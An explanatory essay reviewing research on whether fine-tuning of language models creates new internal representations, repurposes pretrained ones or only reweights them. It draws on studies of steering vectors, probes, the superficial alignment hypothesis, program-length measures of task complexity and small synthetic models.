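# Does Fine-Tuning Create New Representations or Reuse Pretrained Ones?

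## Pretraining, fine-tuning and three ways a model could change

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, which usually takes most of the computation, developers train the network to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further, on much less data, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or reasons at length before it answers.

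Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models had the fact but presented it differently, which might suggest that fine-tuning adds little of its own.

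Whether that is right depends on what happens inside the network. Fine-tuning might build representations that the base model lacked, connect existing ones to new uses, or only change how strongly existing ones act. A representation here is an internal state of the model that stands for something, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement, and that later processing uses as information about that thing.

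### Why behaviour does not settle it

A model's outputs are a poor guide to which of these changes has happened. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings from an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on strings that used only half of the expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the omitted half. But when an omitted expansion appeared in the input, a model's internal state was still almost identical to its state for a retained expansion of the same symbol, and its predictions were still close to optimal. The internal states diverged only after orders of magnitude more training.

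Natural language gave a similar result. A model trained on English and French text stopped writing French within the first hundred steps of English-only fine-tuning, but its internal states still distinguished coherent French from shuffled French until after the hundredth step. When the researchers reintroduced French early enough, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning became much harder later on.

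Luo and colleagues trace the suppression of the output to the training signal, and the later decay of the representation to accumulated noise. Their evidence is how the timing of each depended on the step size η. After *t* training steps, a steady push moves a parameter a distance proportional to η*t*, whereas random noise moves it only about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for noise. Suppression of the output followed the first rule and decay of the representation followed the second. Because this fine-tuning only narrowed what the models already did, the result bears on how a model loses a behaviour and much less on how it gains one.

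Improvements after fine-tuning can be just as hard to interpret. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the random seed. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between pairs of cities, using only problems whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median model scored 0.89 on new problems of this kind. On problems that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across models.

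Differences in representations explained much of the gap. Pulling two poor models' internal states toward those of a good model raised their mixed-region accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to imitate the good model's outputs left their accuracy at the floor. The poor models still fit the fine-tuning task by reshaping their pretrained representations, whereas good models could mostly use theirs unchanged. Two models can therefore get the same score on the same task even if one reuses its representations and the other rebuilds them, and telling these cases apart requires examining the models' internal states.

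### From base model to assistant

The training stages differ in what they reward. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where *x* is a text of *T* tokens from the training corpus and $x_{<t}$ is everything before position *t*. Nothing in the formula concerns helpfulness or honesty. It does reward any internal state that helps with prediction, and a great many properties of people and of the world help with predicting text.

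Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective as pretraining but trains the model on demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response. *Controllable AI* (2026) repeats a common textbook view that this stage elicits and formats existing abilities more than it teaches new ones. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a related but stronger claim.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes two main methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first needs a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to score answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

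In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO is one such method. The reward can also be an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Training with these checks has produced models that reason at length. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and notes that the share has grown a great deal since. He expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter training recipes.

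The distinction between "base" and "fine-tuned" models has also become less clear. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, continued with 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective "mid-training", and then used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The pretraining corpora already include instruction data in the style of supervised fine-tuning, and mid-training adds records of AI agents at work. If a researcher finds a representation of "the assistant is following an instruction" in a base model of this type, the model may well have learned it from demonstrations it saw before fine-tuning.

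### Directions, probes and steering

For each token, at each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, its activations. In the K2-Horizon models the list has between 1,536 and 6,144 entries. The main channel for these numbers is the residual stream, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe as a shared memory that every layer updates by addition:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

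Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's numbers separately. Because each layer adds its result to the stream, a later layer can use the output of a much earlier one.

A direction is a line in this space of activations along which one property varies. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain a truthfulness direction by averaging a model's activations over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. In an invented example with three entries instead of thousands, if true statements average (2, 2, 0) and false ones average (0, 2, 1), the direction is the difference, *d* = (2, 0, −1). For a false statement with activations *h* = (0, 5, 1), multiplying *h* and *d* entry by entry and adding the results gives −1.

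A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Du and colleagues' probe passes this score through the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of −1 becomes 0.27, so the probe classifies the statement as false. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + λ*d*, where λ sets the strength and sign of the change. With λ = 1, the activations become (2, 5, 0), the score rises to 4, and the probe's output rises to 0.98. The middle entry, which may encode something unrelated, stays the same. The experimenter then checks whether the model's answer has switched to "true".

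The same technique works on more complex behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) added or subtracted a vector to make a reasoning model more or less likely to backtrack (drop one approach and try another). But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the architecture. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, since the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or steered too weakly.

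A feature is a property that a model encodes. Researchers usually identify it with a direction, or with an entry in a dictionary of directions that a second network has learned from the activations. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task after the experimenter disables every other connection. Researchers compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It makes sense to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version this way because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations begin in the same coordinate system.

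### Reweighting, recruitment and creation

With these tools, the three possibilities become claims that an experiment can count for or against.

Reweighting means that fine-tuning changes how strongly or how often an existing representation is active, but not how the model uses it. If that is all that has happened, a direction from the base model should have the same effect when an experimenter adds it to either model. The fine-tuned model would differ only in how readily it activates the direction on its own. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Training only steering vectors improved reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning did for nearly all pairs of models and datasets. The paper presents this as direct evidence that the base models already had the ability, but that conclusion depends largely on its "working assumption"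 that a steering vector can amplify existing features and cannot create new ones. Where steering fell short, LoRA, a method that makes small, structured changes to the weights, closed the gap in most cases.

Recruitment means that fine-tuning connects an existing representation to a new downstream use. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) formalize this in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a modelling assumption they do not set out to test. In their setup, pretraining gives the model a function *h* that turns inputs into representations. Fine-tuning keeps *h* fixed and learns a new function *f* that turns those representations into the desired output, so the whole model is *f*(*h*(*x*)). Under recruitment, the direction should be present in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models but have the new effect only in the fine-tuned one.

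In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) report this pattern for backtracking. They computed a vector from the activations of the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it to a reasoning model built on that base made the reasoning model backtrack. The base model did not backtrack when they added the same vector, or when they added a very similar one computed from the reasoning model. The result covers one reasoning model and one part of the backtracking mechanism, and the researchers present it as an existence proof.

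Creation means that fine-tuning produces a representation that the base model lacked, so a search of the base model's activations should find no counterpart. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because a search may fail only because the method is weak or the layer is wrong. The base model would lack activations that vary with the property in question along the relevant direction. The direction itself always exists, because any list of numbers of the right length is a direction in the base model's activation space.

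A large overall change in the activations does not show that fine-tuning created new representations either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies semantic roles, or who did what to whom in a sentence. Fine-tuning on this task heavily reorganised the deeper layers, whose similarity to the pretrained versions fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Yet linear probes also found role information in the pretrained model, with modest F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 10 to 26%. This shows that fine-tuning did not supply all of the information, but it does not show that the fine-tuned model relies on the same encoding.

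Zhang and colleagues stress a more general weakness of probes: they can decode a property from activations with high accuracy even if the model never uses it. Such information is not yet a representation in the sense above, which requires later processing to use it. If fine-tuning makes the model use this information for the first time, one researcher may call that recruiting an old representation and another may call it creating a new one. Interventions on the base model help because they can show whether the information had any effect before fine-tuning.

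The three are not mutually exclusive. Du and colleagues found signs of several kinds of change, and of no change, in a single family, Llama 3.1 8B and its fine-tuned versions. The base model's truthfulness direction carried over to the Instruct model. On statements about cities, it moved the Instruct model's answers 90% of the way to the opposite verdict, compared with 88% for the Instruct model's own direction. The refusal direction mostly did not carry over. The Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while the base model's direction produced refusals in only 8% of cases. In an intermediate version that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone, the base model's direction produced refusals in 85% of cases, so the later stages of training may account for much of the difference.

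The results for factual knowledge were mixed. When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the fine-tuned versions, the fact almost always transferred, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that the fine-tuned models kept the old knowledge representations and also developed new ones. A new representation in this sense may be only a new encoding of an old fact. A single conclusion about fine-tuning as a whole is therefore likely to be wrong about some part of the model, so it is more useful to consider each representation separately.

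### Shopping lists and inventory lists

Recruitment also raises the question of what a representation is for. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, retells an example that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested in 1957. The same written list of groceries can serve as a shopping list of what to buy or as an inventory of what was bought. If an inventory doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong, whereas a mismatch with a shopping list means the shopper bought the wrong things.

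Millikan calls the inventory kind of representation descriptive and the shopping-list kind directive. A descriptive representation is supposed to match how things are, and is true or false. A directive representation is supposed to bring about the condition it represents, and is satisfied or unsatisfied. Millikan argues that a representation can be both at once.

Pretraining seems to favour the inventory kind of representation. Suppose a direction in a base model tracks whether a speaker in the text is polite. It helps the model predict what that speaker will write next, and it is inaccurate if it marks a rude speaker as polite. Fine-tuning then trains the model to be polite itself, and the same direction comes to shape the model's own answers. The direction may still describe a polite speaker, who is now the assistant. Or it may have become more like a shopping list, in which case a rude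 answer means that the answer is wrong, not the direction.

Of the three hypotheses, recruitment gives the most reason to think that a representation's role has changed, because it keeps the representation but alters its use, and use is what separates Anscombe's two lists. Reweighting gives little reason to think so because it leaves the use alone, and a newly created representation has no earlier role to change from. Even under recruitment, a new effect on behaviour is not enough to make a representation directive. In Millikan's example, a person's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps guide what they do about the rain, but it is still a description of the closet. Similarly, a steering experiment can show that a direction drives behaviour without showing whether it is descriptive or directive.

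## How much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a base model learned in pretraining, a little fine-tuning should be enough. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by counting how many examples, trained parameters or prompt words it takes to turn a base model into a capable assistant. The counts are often very small, and some researchers conclude that fine-tuning is superficial. Others have found that some abilities keep improving long after the first thousand examples.

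### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, here meaning the fine-tuning that produces an assistant, teaches the model which formats to use with users. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

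"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful style. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading chatbots of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

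None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation with several turns. The model could still hold one, though it lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to converse came from pretraining and that a little supervision could invoke it.

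Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing the token choices of base and fine-tuned models. They had a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic ("However", "Thank") or belonged to refusals and disclaimers.

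This comparison favors the base model because, at every position, it continues an answer that the fine-tuned model has already begun. The comparison also gives a digit that determines the answer no more weight than a comma.

Lin and colleagues then used no fine-tuning at all. Their method, URIAL, places some general instructions and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in total, before the user's question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. Llama 2 7B, a weaker base model, scored 4.33, compared with 4.47 for its fine-tuned version. Lin and colleagues did not recommend the prompt as a general replacement for fine-tuning, since coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it.

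### Thirteen parameters

A third line of evidence comes from counting the parameters that training has to change. In the most extreme result so far, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems. Training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%.

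Their method is a reduced form of LoRA. Ordinary LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, which it trains. Even at its smallest setting, this means about 3 million trained numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Morris and colleagues instead start from the singular value decomposition of *W*, which breaks the matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. They keep only the strongest pairs, as the matrices *U*, Σ and *V*, and add

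$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Here each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many weight matrices in the network share the same $v_i$, so 13 numbers can alter the whole model. But they can only recombine the directions that each weight matrix already uses most strongly.

With the same 13 parameters, supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because it requires the model to absorb more information than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check marks each attempted solution right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. A demonstration has no such mark, so the model has to fit every token, including wording that is irrelevant to the maths.

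The headline result should be discounted somewhat, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the 13 parameters came on top of extensive earlier fine-tuning. Qwen models also needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every scale, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. In a second set of experiments, they take the model's GSM8K score before this training from earlier work. That score is 88.2%, and training 13 parameters improves on it by less than four points. The gain is larger across six maths benchmarks, most of them harder, where the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only amplifies existing ones is a separate dispute.

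### Abilities that keep improving

The early evidence relied heavily on the preferences of people or models, which can be a very poor measure of ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that required chaining several facts, GPT-4o's preferences did agree with accuracy.

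Measured by accuracy, performance did not level off as it had in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models from three families on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and fact-chaining questions. Accuracy *P* grew roughly as a power of the number of examples *D*:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If *b* were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Under such a law, each added example helps less than the one before, but adding more always improves accuracy.

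They also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. In mathematics this difference is less clear than it first appears, because the total number of mistakes correlated almost as strongly with formatting errors (*r*² = 0.93) as with reasoning errors (*r*² = 0.98).

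Raghavendra and colleagues also collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff and wrote questions that required combining each event with an older fact, such as naming the father of 2023's most-streamed artist on Spotify. Even with the news item in the prompt, the base model answered only 34% correctly. A version they had first fine-tuned to reason in steps, using only older material, answered 71% correctly. Fine-tuning the base model on the LIMA examples, which mostly teach style, raised its score to 48%, so a good part of the gap seems to come from format rather than a new ability to use information.

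Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is the wrong conclusion to draw from this. He points to OLMoE Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version kept most of the first version's pretraining but changed the later training, and its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. He attributes such gains to extracting potential from the base model. So a large gain from extra fine-tuning is evidence against the claim that a little fine-tuning is enough, but it does not show that the base model lacked the ability.

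Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave "superficial" a definition that they could test. A transformer's last step multiplies its final activations *h* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of a base model and trained only a correction to this matrix, so that the scores became

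$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They chose ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the fine-tuned model's. They count whatever this recovers as superficial knowledge and the rest as deeper.

For Llama 2, the corrected base model matched the official chat model on safety and toxicity. The 7B base model gave harmful answers to 66% of the dangerous requests in the test, and the corrected model gave none. In mathematics, the correction closed only part of the gap. The base model solved 3.7% of GSM8K problems, the corrected model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. In one example, the corrected model set out a bakery bill in the chat model's orderly style and got all three subtotals right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model gave the correct total of 694, which Lin and colleagues' method would count as a difference of one token.

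The safety result is better evidence about mechanism than a count of examples. Only the output layer was replaced, so the base model's final activations must already have contained what the new layer needed to refuse. The corrected base model therefore recruits existing representations, but Llama 2's chat version may refuse in a different way.

### Measuring a task by its shortest program

By 2025 the two sides were measuring different things, and neither had precisely defined "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a common unit, the length of a computer program in bits.

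In their framework, a task *T* consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring each answer. For school maths problems, the input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the rule gives 1 for "five" and 0 for anything else. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The task complexity at score δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

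$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

For 90% accuracy on school maths, this is presumably a very long program, since it has to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. The conditional version lets the program read a model's weights θ without counting their length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

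The difference between the two quantities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the whole trade-off between program length and score rather than setting a threshold for "low".

No general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper bound. So the researchers wrote many programs and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. The programs are Python scripts with attached data. Their length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding a good program.

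They built the programs in three ways, which correspond to the three older arguments for the hypothesis:

- Data programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- Parameter programs contain the finished numbers of an adapter such as LoRA, or in the extreme case a full set of new weights.
- Prompt programs contain text that goes in front of each question and leave the weights alone.

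The researchers use the model itself to compress the text in data and prompt programs. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds very few bits to the program.

In their most striking result, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2% on GSM8K. With an empty prompt, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs on the curves were mostly prompts, and the script needed to run a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was of this kind, only 654 bits remained for the compressed prompt, less than a typical sentence of plain text. That is too little space for the rules of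 arithmetic and English, so nearly everything the model used to solve the problems must have come from its weights.

Higher scores required longer programs. In the middle range, the best programs usually contained training data, and the longest programs always contained parameters. The table gives some of the program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report for base models. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as using only lowercase letters, and BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation.

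| Base model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English–French translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% (its best) |
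| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% (its best) |

The last row may mostly reflect how loose the upper bound is, which would make it weaker evidence against superficiality than it appears. Storing all of SmolLM3's roughly 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 6 gigabytes, so this program is in effect a complete fine-tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the maths training data at about 30 million bits. In principle, a program that stored the data and repeated the same training would produce the same model and be less than a thousandth as long.

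The same figures show that the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to how much information went into it. Researchers had previously compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter and considered this impressively small. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the dataset.

### After post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured the models with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training (all the later fine-tuning). With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. Pretraining made high scores possible, though the best ones needed the long programs in the table. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. It also made the necessary programs much shorter. For both post-trained models, programs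 longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought almost no further improvement.

The researchers interpret this as what it means for post-training to bring knowledge back to the surface. They caution that the post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the collapse. They ran two more tasks to try to separate the effects.

A more basic problem with the interpretation is that conditional complexity counts only what the program has to add to the weights. If post-training teaches a model something new, that information moves into the weights, and the program gets shorter just as it would if post-training had made old knowledge easier to reach. Developers post-trained SmolLM3 on 37.5 billion tokens and the Olmo3 family on 45 billion, which could contain plenty of new information. The measurements on the base models are therefore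 better evidence for the hypothesis than the collapse is. They show that about 5 million bits are enough to bring Olmo3-7B to 67.6% on GSM8K, whatever its developers used.

### The reply to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that their definition is consistent with the finding that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning. The critics had assumed that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best score almost immediately. Under the definition, a task's complexity depends on the target score, and reaching some scores may take an arbitrarily large amount of information. A 151-kilobyte program gets Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that mastering the task might take considerably more information.

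This reply works partly by weakening the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues claimed that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's capabilities. The weaker version is only that short programs reach good scores on many hard tasks, which is compatible with everything Raghavendra and colleagues measured. It is also difficult to test in full, because nobody knows how to estimate the length of the shortest program that solves school maths without a pretrained model. Without that estimate, we can't calculate what share of the necessary information pretraining supplied.

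They object that retraining the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, is a bad way to find short programs. When they tried it on Olmo3-7B, it produced longer programs and lower scores than the alternatives. They see no reason why only knowledge that a linear layer can read out should count as superficial. Their objection is fair if the question is how much information an adaptation needs. But restricting the change to one layer is useful for studying what fine-tuning does inside a model, because it shows where the change is.

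### Why a short program does not identify the mechanism

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose another measure in bits. It concerns what a particular training run absorbs, and does not involve a search for the shortest program. Before each update, they count the bits that the current model would need to encode the next training label. They add these up over *n* examples and subtract what the final model would need for *n* new ones:

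$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Suppose four labels take 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits to encode as training proceeds, and the final model needs 1 bit for each new label. The model has then absorbed 10 − 4 = 6 bits. Random labels give a value near zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples. Donoway and colleagues hope to use the measure to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one, since both can produce the same rise in accuracy. They say it tracks predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information".

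Task complexity has the same limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues first set out to study how a model's features change during adaptation, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations. But two autoencoders trained on the same version of a model learned vastly different features, so they could not tell which differences came from the adaptation. After some months they gave up on this approach and turned to program length.

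A prompt program changes no weights, so the base model responds to it using mechanisms learned in pretraining. But a fine-tuned model with the same score may work differently. In Yang and Park's experiments with small models of city geometry, some models learned a task by reusing their pretrained representations, while others learned it by reshaping theirs.

Even a short program that changes the weights could reweight, recruit or create representations, because its length doesn't limit how long it runs or how many weights it alters. For example, a few lines of code could state the rules of an unfamiliar board game and train the model by having it play against itself for months. The model might end up with representations of positions and threats that the base model lacked. Conversely, a program containing 6.2 gigabytes of new weights might do little more than strengthen or weaken existing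 directions.

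## Small models whose abilities are known before fine-tuning

It is hard to show that a base model lacks an ability, because a search can miss it and the pretraining data is too large to check by hand. Some researchers avoid this problem by using small models whose abilities they set in advance, either by writing the weights themselves or by generating all the training data from known rules. They can then tell whether an ability that appears after fine-tuning is new, and if an ability seems to disappear, they know exactly what to look for inside the model.

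*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used this design, pretraining transformers on invented facts. Each pretraining sequence gave several attributes of one subject, with "grammar" tokens marking each attribute's type. The test sequences had no grammar tokens and listed several subjects with one attribute each, always of the same type. As a rough analogy, a model that knows people's birthplaces and professions might see "Ada, London, Bruno, Rome, Clara" and have to work out that Clara's birthplace comes next.

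The pretrained models could recall the facts but failed this test. They passed it after fine-tuning on sequences that had a different structure but also required them to infer the type, even for subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. The facts about those subjects must have come from pretraining, so fine-tuning taught the models to use stored facts in a new way, which is consistent with recruitment. Inferring the type may also have required something new.

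### Retraining a letter counter

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or only changes how it uses old ones. They built some of their models with Tracr, a library that compiles a program into a transformer's weights. Their main program counted how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, so the model had a counter for *a* but none for *b*.

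Other models, with about 3 million parameters, learned from data in the usual way. Jain and colleagues generated the training strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which expands symbols using randomly chosen rules. Tokens before each string specified the task, such as counting, and the letter it applied to. The researchers controlled how well the model could count *b*'s before fine-tuning by varying how often these tokens specified *b*, from 0.1% to 30% of the time. At the lowest frequency, the model counted *b*'s correctly 27% of the time, compared with 100% for *a*'s.

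They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count *b*'s, and in some of the fine-tuning data they planted a shortcut. For the grammar models, every string with the shortcut had exactly one more *b* than *a*. If *f*(*x*) is the number of *a*'s in the string *x*, a model can get all of these right by computing

$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$$

The old ability is then only "weakly relevant" to the new task, because building on it works for the fine-tuning data but not for strings in general. A wrapper is a small, localised change, like *g*, laid over an intact ability. Jain and colleagues usually found wrappers in the later half of the model and expected that removing one would restore the old ability.

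The model's outputs alone suggest that fine-tuning replaced one ability with another. In one condition, *b* was rare in pretraining and the shortcut was present in all the fine-tuning data. After 10,000 steps, the model counted *b*'s with 100% accuracy in strings with the shortcut and 0% in strings without it. Its accuracy at counting *a*'s in strings without the shortcut fell from 100% to 17.5%.

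### Finding the old counter

To see whether the *a*-counter had survived, Jain and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned models, which means setting some of their weights to zero. They chose the weights by a standard approximation. Removing a weight *w* changes the loss *L* on a task by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Suppose a weight is 2, and each unit added to it raises the loss on counting *a*'s by 0.3. Setting the weight to zero should then lower the loss by about 0.6. The researchers made this estimate for the whole network and removed the neurons that seemed to harm the old task most.

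After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a*'s and lowered accuracy on *b*'s. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on *a*'s by over 60%. The pruned model gave a range of answers, so it had not just settled on one common number. Choosing which neurons to remove used the correct answers for the old task, which makes pruning a little like retraining, but deleting a few neurons could hardly build a counter from nothing.

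Results from linear probes were consistent with this. In most conditions, a probe could predict the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's activations about as well as from the pretrained model's, with a similar pattern across layers.

The researchers also introduced a test they call reverse fine-tuning. They took a model they had fine-tuned to count *b*'s and trained it to count *a*'s again. If the ability comes back much faster than a comparable model can learn it, fine-tuning probably left most of it in place. Their control was a model pretrained to count *b*'s and then fine-tuned to count *a*'s. It had already learned the grammar and how to count, but had no *a*-counter to recover.

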